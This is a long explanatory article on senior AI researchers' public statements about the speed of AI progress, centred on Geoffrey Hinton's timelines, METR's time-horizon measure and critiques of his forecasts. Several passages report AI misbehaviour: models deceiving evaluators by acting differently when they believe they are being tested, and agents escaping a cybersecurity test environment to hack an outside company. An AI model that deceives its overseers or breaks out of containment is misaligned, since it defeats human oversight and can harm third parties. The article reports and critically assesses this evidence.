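# What senior AI researchers have said in public about the speed of AI progress

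## What it means to say that AI is moving faster than expected

Since 2023, several computer scientists with decades of experience have said in public that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing faster than they expected, and some have added that this frightens them. Other, equally senior researchers think the progress is narrower or slower than it looks. Both groups are mostly discussing large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions, reason and act on a computer. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make these systems possible, said on CNN on 28 December 2025 that "It's progressed even faster than I thought" (reported in Alleyne, *A Stark Warning*, 2025).

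A long-serving researcher here means someone whose career in computing or AI began well before 2012. That year, Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a many-layered neural network, which set off the boom in deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. Hinton, who began his research in the 1970s, qualifies, as do Donald Knuth, Douglas Hofstadter, Richard Sutton, Rodney Brooks, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who were among the most alarmed people in autumn 2026, count as exceptions because they made their careers in the field after the boom had begun.

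Five of the seven veterans hold the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives each year for lasting contributions to computing. People often compare it to a Nobel Prize, since computing has none. The award honours past work rather than skill in forecasting, and its holders disagree sharply about where AI is going.

### Pace, timeline and concern

In the same CNN interview Hinton said that AI can do tasks about twice as long every seven months or so, that in a few years it will take over whole software projects, and that it has become better at deceiving people. Listeners could easily hear one message, but he had made three separate claims. One concerns pace, meaning how fast the best systems' test results improve. Another is a timeline, an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level. The remark about deception expresses a concern, a judgment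 that the technology is dangerous. Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, fitted a date and a fear into still less space when he wrote that the "intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" and that he was "scared, sad, and angry", in words that Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway in which AI does the research that produces better AI.)

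A person can hold any of the three without the others. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl pointed out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% at the start of the year to about 25%. Someone could accept this evidence of a fast pace and have no opinion on when AI will match people at all kinds of tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that the newest models are far better at coding than their predecessors, but denies that this is evidence of an important step towards superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work).

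Speakers who give AI timelines are often predicting different events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists some that people currently use: when a system with given abilities exists, when AI changes something in the physical world, when AI has taken over AI research, when human decisions no longer matter, and when everyone dies. Two people who both say they have "short timelines" may therefore be predicting events that are years apart. People who expect an early date also don't necessarily dread it. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, observes that people interpret the same rising curve as a sign of both mass unemployment and a utopia of automated abundance.

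Some concerns about AI are about what it already does, and would remain even if progress stopped. For example, Hinton told CNN that companies should have to test their chatbots properly, after reports that some chatbots had encouraged children to kill themselves.

The claims support one another only when combined with further assumptions. Fast progress brings the date for reaching a goal closer if the goal stays fixed and nothing else delays it. A close date is alarming to someone who believes that making AI safe will take longer.

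### What surprise can and cannot reveal

A researcher who says AI is moving "faster than I expected" is comparing actual progress with an earlier expectation. If the gap is wide, AI may have moved quickly or the researcher may have guessed too low, and the statement alone isn't enough to tell which.

Whether AI progress seems faster than expected depends on what each person had forecast, as reactions to a single estimate in November 2026 show. METR, a nonprofit that The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes as an outside evaluator of leading AI models, studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities there were growing roughly twice as fast as before. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Mowshowitz,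 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised only by how many others were surprised, and he told those who now revised their views heavily that they must have made a mistake earlier.

A claim that AI is moving faster than expected is easier to check against a written forecast that gives a quantity and a date. Researchers seldom cite one in interviews, so listeners have to rely on the speaker's memory of earlier expectations. Repeated surprise in the same direction is more informative than a single case. A forecaster who underestimates progress once may have been unlucky, but one who does so again two years later either corrected too little or is forecasting a process that is itself speeding up. AI researchers' record as forecasters is therefore part of the evidence.

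### The time horizon

Judging the pace of AI progress without relying on anyone's expectations requires a scale that can measure both a weak system from 2019 and a strong one from 2026. Ordinary benchmarks, or standard test sets, do this badly because models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder tests that replace them are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains this problem. METR addressed it by rating every task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

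*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) built the original version from 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. The researchers hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and collected more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timing.

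Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that the fitting procedure picks for each model. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p comes out at one half, whatever β may be. So h is the 50% time horizon, while β governs how steeply the chances fall off.

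A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and the rate varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved around a third, always failed around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

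A 50% success rate is also a low bar, as Marcus complains. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons for 80% success, which were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. If the formula holds at higher success rates and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, the 95% horizon would be about a thirtieth of the 50% one. METR does not have enough tasks to measure the 95% horizon directly.

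### From one hour to 27

In the 2025 data, the time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a plausible range of 166 to 240 days. Hinton quoted this figure on television as seven months. By July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months during 2024.

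Growth in the time horizon had sped up by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. The table starts from that hour and shows how long the horizon would be 20 months later, in November 2026, at different rates of growth.

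| Assumed doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.7 | about 3 hours |
| 7 months | 2.9 | about 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 4.8 | about 27 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | about 47 hours |

Extending the seven-month trend would have given about seven hours, and the actual result was nearly four times that. The same result would have disappointed someone who had assumed 3.6 months from the start.

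The comparison between the two dates is rough, mainly because METR had to change the tasks when the old set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for a model, so a new selection may raise or lower every model's horizon at once. If the set stays the same, such an error shifts all the points together without changing the slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted their trend more than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the new tasks had introduced an error of that size at the November end only, the true horizon would be between about 12 and 62 hours,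 and the implied doubling time between 5.6 and 3.4 months, still faster than seven months.

Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular. This made some of the earlier growth in horizons easier, but not the growth from one hour upwards.

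None of this yields a date for human-level AI, because a person who expects slower progress can still expect human-level AI sooner if they set a lower bar for it. Suppose one person thinks that AI will match human workers once it can handle a 40-hour task, and expects a doubling every seven months. Starting from 27 hours, that would take four months. A second person expects the faster 3.6-month doubling but sets the bar at a project of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, which would take almost three years. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that readers had taken METR's trend as confirmation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, would arrive within five years, when the study said little about AGI. Kwa and colleagues instead projected when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, on software tasks,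 which they placed between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the latest rate, it would reach that horizon in the autumn of 2027.

### What the measure leaves out

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the absolute time horizons were very different, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also tidy, in that a program can score them, they involve nobody else, and mistakes rarely do much harm. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

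Familiarity with the work matters at least as much. The people METR timed started each task without knowing the background, as a new contractor would. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio carried over, a 27-hour task would take an insider about one and a half to five and a half hours. Figures from inside OpenAI fit this estimate well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the unaided success rate of the company's agents (AI systems that take many steps, such as running programs, to reach a goal) at 46% on research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

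The fit is poor at stricter standards. The technology writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These tasks are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than the benchmark trend implies. Lack of context cannot easily explain a gap that large, and AI's reliability on real work looks like the weaker part of the case for rapid progress.

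Judgment is even harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. But newer models were rated "borderline above the bar," while those from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Among the models that METR has tested, an increase of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. The index is broader than METR's measure but has some of the same bias, because the easiest benchmarks to build are those whose answers a machine can check. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found one on three metrics,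 all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

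## Geoffrey Hinton: from decades to years

Hinton has said several times since 2023 that AI is moving faster than he expected. His numerical estimates of when AI will become smarter than people changed a great deal in 2022 and early 2023, but little afterwards.

### Before 2023

In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton for The Wilson Quarterly. Most AI researchers at the time were trying to make machines reason by giving them rules for manipulating symbols. Hinton wanted to build neural networks instead. Wright (2026) remembers in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* that Hinton spoke with energy about "massive parallelism", in which a great many simple connected units work at the same time. A neural network learns by strengthening some connections and weakening others. Hinton recalls in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that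 most computer scientists thought it was nonsense to start with random connection strengths and hope to learn anything complicated.

Wright doesn't say when Hinton expected to succeed, and he doubts that Hinton saw where the approach would lead. Wright had assumed, like most people in AI in 1983, that somebody would have to build the link between words and their meanings into a machine by hand. Large language models are given no dictionary and instead develop a representation of meaning while learning to predict the next word. In 2018 Hinton told an audience that language systems work much better when people put no linguistic knowledge into them.

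Hinton was early and right about the method, but he expected a long wait. In April 2025 he told the American broadcaster CBS that he "didn't think we'd get here in only 40 years", a remark quoted at the top of TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*. When he received the Nobel Prize in Physics in December 2024, an interviewer asked what he would have done differently. He answered that he wished he had worried sooner; he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*).

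Hinton's best-known earlier estimate comes from The New York Times in May 2023. He had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. That March, he had told CBS that until recently he expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. Both times he was recalling a view he had already given up, and the lower ends of the two ranges differ by ten years, though the interviews were only weeks apart. He probably never had a precise number in mind, and the record supports nothing more specific than "decades".

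### Spring 2023

The change began in 2022, while Hinton was still at Google. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* recounts that he had thought language models were powerful but handled language less well than people, and that he started to doubt this that year. In a lecture in Vienna in autumn 2026, he gave two reasons for the change. Google's chatbot PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and he had realised that AI systems can share what they learn far better than people can. Krone's *KI-Pionier* also reports him joking that his famous reason for leaving Google, to speak freely about the risks, made a good story for the media. He was 75 and had also wanted to retire.

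Hinton's resignation became public at the start of May 2023, and he gave a series of interviews soon after. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told MIT Technology Review (quoted in Fortune, 2023), adding that he thought the models were already very close to human intelligence. That week he wrote on Twitter that he now expected digital intelligence to overtake people in five to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

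### A window that has hardly moved

In his Nobel interview of December 2024, Hinton gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years. Then he remembered that this had been his guess a year earlier and changed it to four to 19. He repeated the new range to CBS in April 2025 and added that there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", as quoted in PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. On a podcast in mid-2026 he said superintelligence would probably arrive within 20 years, according to Gazzetta's *Ο «Νονός της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης» προειδοποιεί*. In Vienna that autumn he called 10 years a good estimate and said exponential growth might bring it somewhat sooner. The table converts each answer into calendar years.

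| Occasion | Hinton's estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| CBS, March 2023 | 20 years or less | by 2043 |
| Twitter, May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Nobel interview, December 2024 | 4 to 19 years (50% chance) | 2028 to 2043 |
| CBS, April 2025 | 4 to 19 years; a good chance of 10 or less | 2029 to 2044; by 2035 |
| Big Technology podcast, mid-2026 | probably within 20 years | by 2046 |
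| Vienna lecture, autumn 2026 | about 10 years, perhaps sooner | about 2036 |

The range Hinton gave in April 2025 was no earlier than the one he wrote in May 2023. PPC Land calls it a significant acceleration over his estimates of two years before, but that is true at most in comparison with his March 2023 CBS interview. His "ten years" meant 2035 in one interview and 2036 in a lecture a year and a half later.

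This seems inconsistent with his other statements, since someone who keeps finding progress faster than expected would normally keep bringing the date forward. In the April 2025 interview he also said that AI had developed even faster than he expected, and he called agents more dangerous than systems that only answer questions. Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* that in the CNN interview of December 2025 he was surprised again, this time by reasoning in particular, and said he was probably more worried than in 2023.

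Hinton could have been repeatedly surprised without having reason to change his forecast. His range is 15 years wide, so it could still be reasonable after several surprises. He may also have been surprised by particular abilities without concluding that the remaining steps were any easier. But his correction in the Nobel interview, where he took off one year because one year had passed, suggests that he doesn't recalculate very often. If so, his repeated surprise is weaker evidence than it sounds. He made one very large revision, by early May 2023, and has since described only the direction in which his expectations are moving.

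Hinton's estimates also refer to different events. His March 2023 answer was about general-purpose AI. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, took his April 2025 estimate of "10 years or less" to refer to artificial general intelligence, while PPC Land took it to refer to superintelligence.

In October 2026, Hinton told The Guardian, "We only have a couple of years to adapt", speaking of the "alien beings" that people are now creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The remark sets a deadline for getting ready. Although it sounds like a sharp shortening of his timeline, he can consistently hold that superintelligence is ten years off and that governments must act within two.

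### How copies of a model pool what they learn

Hinton's most frequent argument is that AI systems can share what they learn. He told the BBC in May 2023 that it is as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it" (quoted in another Fortune article, 2023).

The mechanism is a standard part of how companies train large models. Everything a network has learned lies in its connection strengths, which are a long list of numbers. Engineers can load the same list onto a thousand machines and give each machine different text to read. After a small batch of text, each copy works out how every connection strength should change to make its predictions a little better. The machines then average these proposed changes and apply the average everywhere:

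w(new) = w(old) + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

Here w is the list of connection strengths, K is the number of copies, and d₁ to d_K are the changes that the copies propose. Every copy makes the same averaged change, so they are all identical again, and each has learned something from text that only one of them read. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike, so the strength of a connection in one would be useless in another. People have to put what they know into sentences, and listeners have to adjust their own connections until they could have produced the same sentence. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion connections that uses 16 bits for each change would exchange 16 trillion bits in one round, or 160 billion times as much. Much of that is redundant, and engineers have compressed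 such updates several hundredfold without harming the result. Even after a 600-fold compression, the model would exchange more than 200 million times as much information as a sentence carries.

The advantage is real, but the picture of 10,000 people overstates it in two ways. First, the copies pool what they learn only during training. Once a company releases a chatbot, its connection strengths normally stay fixed, so information from one user doesn't reach the next unless the company later trains on the conversation. Second, extra copies bring diminishing returns. Averaging mostly cancels out the noise from what each copy happened to read, and this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred times as many copies reduce it only tenfold. Beyond some point, more copies hardly speed up learning.

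More basically, the argument doesn't show how fast AI will progress. Pooling explains how a machine can come to know more than any person, and it is a decent reason to think that digital systems could eventually surpass people. But engineers had been training networks on many machines in this way for about a decade before 2023, and only the importance Hinton attached to the method was new.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

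Hinton's other structural argument compares the number of connections in chatbots and brains. On the CBS programme 60 Minutes in October 2023, he said that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots held far more knowledge than any person. If knowledge is stored in connections, a chatbot must store much more in each one. How well a system does this depends on its learning algorithm. Language models use backpropagation, which starts from an error in the output and works backwards through the network to find how much each connection contributed. Hinton infers that backpropagation may be better than whatever the brain uses.

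The factor of 100 could be far too high or far too low because its premises are imprecise. A chatbot mostly knows things that can be written down, while a brain also has to see, balance, recognise faces and reach for a cup. A living synapse is a complicated chemical device, and nobody knows how many stored numbers are equivalent to one.

A more serious objection is that people learn from much less data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion connections, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A child of 13 has heard something like 100 million words at most. The model thus needed about 150,000 times as much language, and by that measure the brain has a much better algorithm.

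Hinton compares the brain with language models in his lectures. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has 100 trillion brain connections, or 50,000 for every second of experience. The brain therefore has many connections and must learn as much as possible from few experiences, while a language model must fit an enormous amount of experience into comparatively few connections. Which learning algorithm is better depends on whether data or connections are scarce.

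He has also answered the objection that neural networks need more examples than people do to learn a task. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that an untrained network should not be compared with an adult, who brings years of learning to any new task. Once a large model has been trained, he argued, it can also pick up a new task from a handful of examples. This is a fair point, but a model loses what it picks up from examples in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it and feeds it back. The "new" task also often resembles something in the training text.

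The objection is then stronger in some fields than in others. In programming and mathematics, a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers, so a learner that needs a great deal of data is at little disadvantage. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated in those same fields. Where experience is slow and expensive to collect, as in running a company or treating a rare disease, the brain's ability to learn from little data should matter much more. Gary Marcus, who annotated the 60 Minutes transcript line by line, writes in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that Hinton is "wrong about some of the science, but right about what's at stake".

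### Jokes, reasoning and deception

Hinton also changed his mind because of what he saw models do. He was impressed that PaLM could explain jokes, because he had long treated this ability as a criterion for genuine understanding. To explain a pun, a system has to recognize both meanings and see why the listener expected one rather than the other.

The model had met the criterion only for fairly easy jokes. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2023), Hessel and colleagues asked people to compare explanations of winning captions from The New Yorker's cartoon contest. The judges preferred explanations written by a person to those by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in more than two-thirds of cases. Hinton still had reason to be surprised, because no one had programmed the model to explain jokes, and a few years earlier no system could do so.

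Wright gives a similar case from the same period. The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on stories in which a character believes something false and the reader must work out what the character will do. GPT-3, released in 2020, answered 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 95%. Some of the improvement may have come from memorization, because such stories are common in textbooks and other researchers soon found that small changes to them could make the models of that time fail.

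Hinton said on 60 Minutes in October 2023 that AI might well reason better than people in five years, so his prediction can be checked in October 2028. On CNN, he cited a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and the doubling has since turned out to be faster. That trend is the best supported of his reasons for thinking AI is moving fast, at least for work that a computer can check.

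Hinton's claim about deception is harder to assess. He told CNN that an AI which believes someone is trying to stop it will try to deceive people to carry on. Wright describes a 2024 experiment in which the research group Apollo Research let models find a fake internal memo stating that they were still under evaluation and would not go into use if they failed. Several models then behaved as the evaluators wanted more often during the evaluation than after they thought it was over. The experiment is good evidence that models can deceive strategically when their instructions conflict with what their overseers want. But the researchers set up that conflict, so the result cannot show how often such deception happens in ordinary use, and Hinton's claim that an AI will deceive people goes further than the evidence.

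In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment for cybersecurity skills and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton told The Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The break-in is stronger evidence than a planted memo because nobody staged it, but it bears more on whether companies can contain their systems than on how fast the systems improve.

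### The radiology forecast

Hinton made his most famous forecast, and his worst, at a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, when he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He reasoned that a computer could gain far more experience than any doctor, an early form of the argument he now makes about language models. The five-year deadline passed in 2021 and the ten-year deadline in autumn 2026.

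The radiology profession grew. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

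Hinton's forecast was more accurate about what AI can do than about jobs. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who worked without it, and had 44% fewer images to read. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI on only one kind of image. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss findings with other doctors and carry legal responsibility for the result. Most AI products handle one narrow question and often do worse in a hospital whose machines and patients differ from those in the training data.

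Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues that cheaper scan reading can also increase the demand for radiologists. He makes the argument in an interview covered by 董 in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, where he separates the tasks in a job from its purpose. He says AI has automated some of a radiologist's tasks, so a hospital can handle more patients and earn more, and it then needs at least as many radiologists as before.

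In a 2025 email to The New York Times, Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly when he said to stop training radiologists. He wrote that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to read most scans together. The concession is incomplete because his advice was about staffing, whatever he meant about images, and a country that had followed it would now be short of radiologists.

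This record should make listeners especially careful when Hinton infers job losses from what AI can do. He did so again on CNN in December 2025, when he said that software projects would soon need very few people. His timeline for superintelligence depends much less on that inference, because it concerns only ability. He has also erred in both directions, expecting a narrow medical application too early and general language ability too late, so neither doubling nor halving his estimates would be a sensible correction.

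### Where the 10 to 20% comes from

Late in 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%, up from an earlier 10%, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024).

Hinton knows of hardly any case where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. His exception is a baby controlling its mother, but he says in the Nobel interview that evolution had to do a lot of work to make this possible and that the gap in intelligence is small. He therefore sees little reason to assume that people would stay in charge of something much smarter than themselves, though he sees no proof that they would lose control either. He considers people on both sides who claim certainty to be "crazy".

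Hinton told CBS in April 2025 that the chance of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and he called his own estimate of 10 to 20% a "wild guess". In a 2024 discussion, he said he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but he lowered his estimate because many colleagues he respects think the risk is much smaller. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, is among those who dismiss the danger. Hinton's figure is therefore a compromise between his own judgment and other people's, and it isn't based on a model or data.

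In Vienna, Hinton presented the number as a way to convey that the possibility is serious, since nobody can establish it statistically. In August 2026 he told CNN that there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

Hinton's guess of about 10% has referred to different risks over time. In 2024 it was the chance of extinction within 30 years. In 2025 he gave it to CBS as the chance that AI takes over, without a deadline. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026, the presenter asked about a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and Hinton answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Spread evenly, 10% is about 0.35% a year over 30 years and about 1% a year over ten. If he meant the 2024 and 2026 answers literally, his estimate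 of the yearly danger may have as much as tripled. More likely, he uses "about one in ten" to express concern and pays less attention to the period.

### Huang's attack and Hinton's reply

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Newsnight, Huang appeared on New York Times columnist Ezra Klein's podcast. When Klein brought up Hinton's estimate, Huang replied, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." He said that the figure was not based on science or research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He also said that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people out of going to college.

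Huang has a great deal of money at stake. Nvidia makes the chips that companies use to train and run most large models, and demand for them had lifted its market value to $5.3 trillion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. When CBS asked him why Americans should trust him on safety, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on customers deploying AI safely. Hinton told an Indian broadcaster that people like Huang have "a large financial interest in not slowing down the progress of AI", as quoted in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. That interest is a reason to check Huang's claims with some care, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

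He is partly right. Hinton's radiology forecast failed, and it is the best known of his forecasts whose dates have passed. But not all of Hinton's forecasts have failed. For decades Hinton held, against most of his field, that large neural networks would learn complicated things from data. They do, and much of Nvidia's present value comes from that. In December 2025 he expected AI to get better still in 2026, which was correct, though easy to predict. The period in which he expects AI to become smarter than people doesn't start until 2028, so that forecast can't have failed yet.

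Huang is also right that Hinton's estimate lacks a scientific basis, which Hinton had conceded on CNN a month earlier. But Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and he has no more data for that figure than Hinton has for 10%. The two figures don't conflict, since Huang's covers about four years and Hinton's covers up to three decades.

Hinton answered in The Guardian on 13 October that he was not predicting anything specific. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He said people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and added that there is no second chance if AI takes over.

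Hinton's bus comparison works even though his exact figure has a weak basis, because people would stay off the bus whether the risk was 5% or 20%. But it depends on the true risk not being tiny, so it won't persuade a sceptic who thinks the risk is one in a million. It also leaves out the fact that a passenger can take the next bus, whereas slowing AI down would delay the medicines and other benefits that Hinton himself expects. The exchange shows that Hinton's number is a judgment and that his record of predictions about jobs is poor, but it doesn't establish how dangerous AI is or how fast it is progressing.

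His defence that he makes no specific predictions is also not quite accurate. In another interview that autumn, he said that an "AI Chernobyl" probably lies ahead, in which autonomous programs might paralyse the world's financial system for a week. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reports that he thinks such an incident is likely within the next year. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he told The Guardian much the same around the start of November and gave a date of the end of 2026 or 2027. Unlike the 10 to 20% estimate, that forecast can be proved wrong, by the end of 2027 at the latest.

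## Douglas Hofstadter and Donald Knuth: two doubters who changed their minds

Unlike Hinton, who spent his career building neural networks and had always expected them to work eventually, Douglas Hofstadter and Donald Knuth had no professional stake in them. Hofstadter, a professor of cognitive science at Indiana University, has written about minds and machines since the 1970s and was for years a well-known critic of language programs. Knuth, of Stanford University, wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard reference work on algorithms, and won the Turing Award in 1974. Language models surprised both men, filling Hofstadter with dread and delighting Knuth.

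### Why Hofstadter expected a long wait

Hofstadter's view of the mind starts from a theorem in logic. Around 1910 Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published *Principia Mathematica*, a system of formal rules that they hoped would support all of mathematics. Russell knew that statements that refer to themselves can lead to contradictions, so he designed the rules to keep them out. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel got around this restriction by giving every formula in the system a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas. He then constructed a statement about numbers that, when decoded, asserts that it has no proof in the system.

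In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize, Hofstadter argued that a self arises in a similar way. A brain is a mass of molecules obeying chemical laws, but its patterns of activity also stand for things in the world, including the brain's owner. He calls this a "strange loop", and he repeated the analogy in a June 2023 podcast, Amy Jo Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*. His book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) treats selves as a matter of degree. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* describes his whimsical unit for them, the huneker. An average person has 100 hunekers, and a mosquito has a tiny fraction of one.

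This theory doesn't require a mind to be made of living cells, and Hofstadter always held that a machine could think in principle. But he expected full human intelligence to need an architecture about as complicated as the brain's. He had also programmed computers since he was 15 and knew they were so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. He thought machines would need hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind.

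### Chess, Chopin and a meeting at Google

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him that experts win by recognising kinds of position, which programs of the 1970s could not do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by calculating enormous numbers of possible moves.

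Hofstadter at first concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had realised. He found music harder to explain away. A program called EMI had begun to compose in the style of famous composers, and he took one of its mazurkas to the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. A pianist played it along with a little-known mazurka by Chopin, and many of the teachers thought the program's piece was the one by Chopin.

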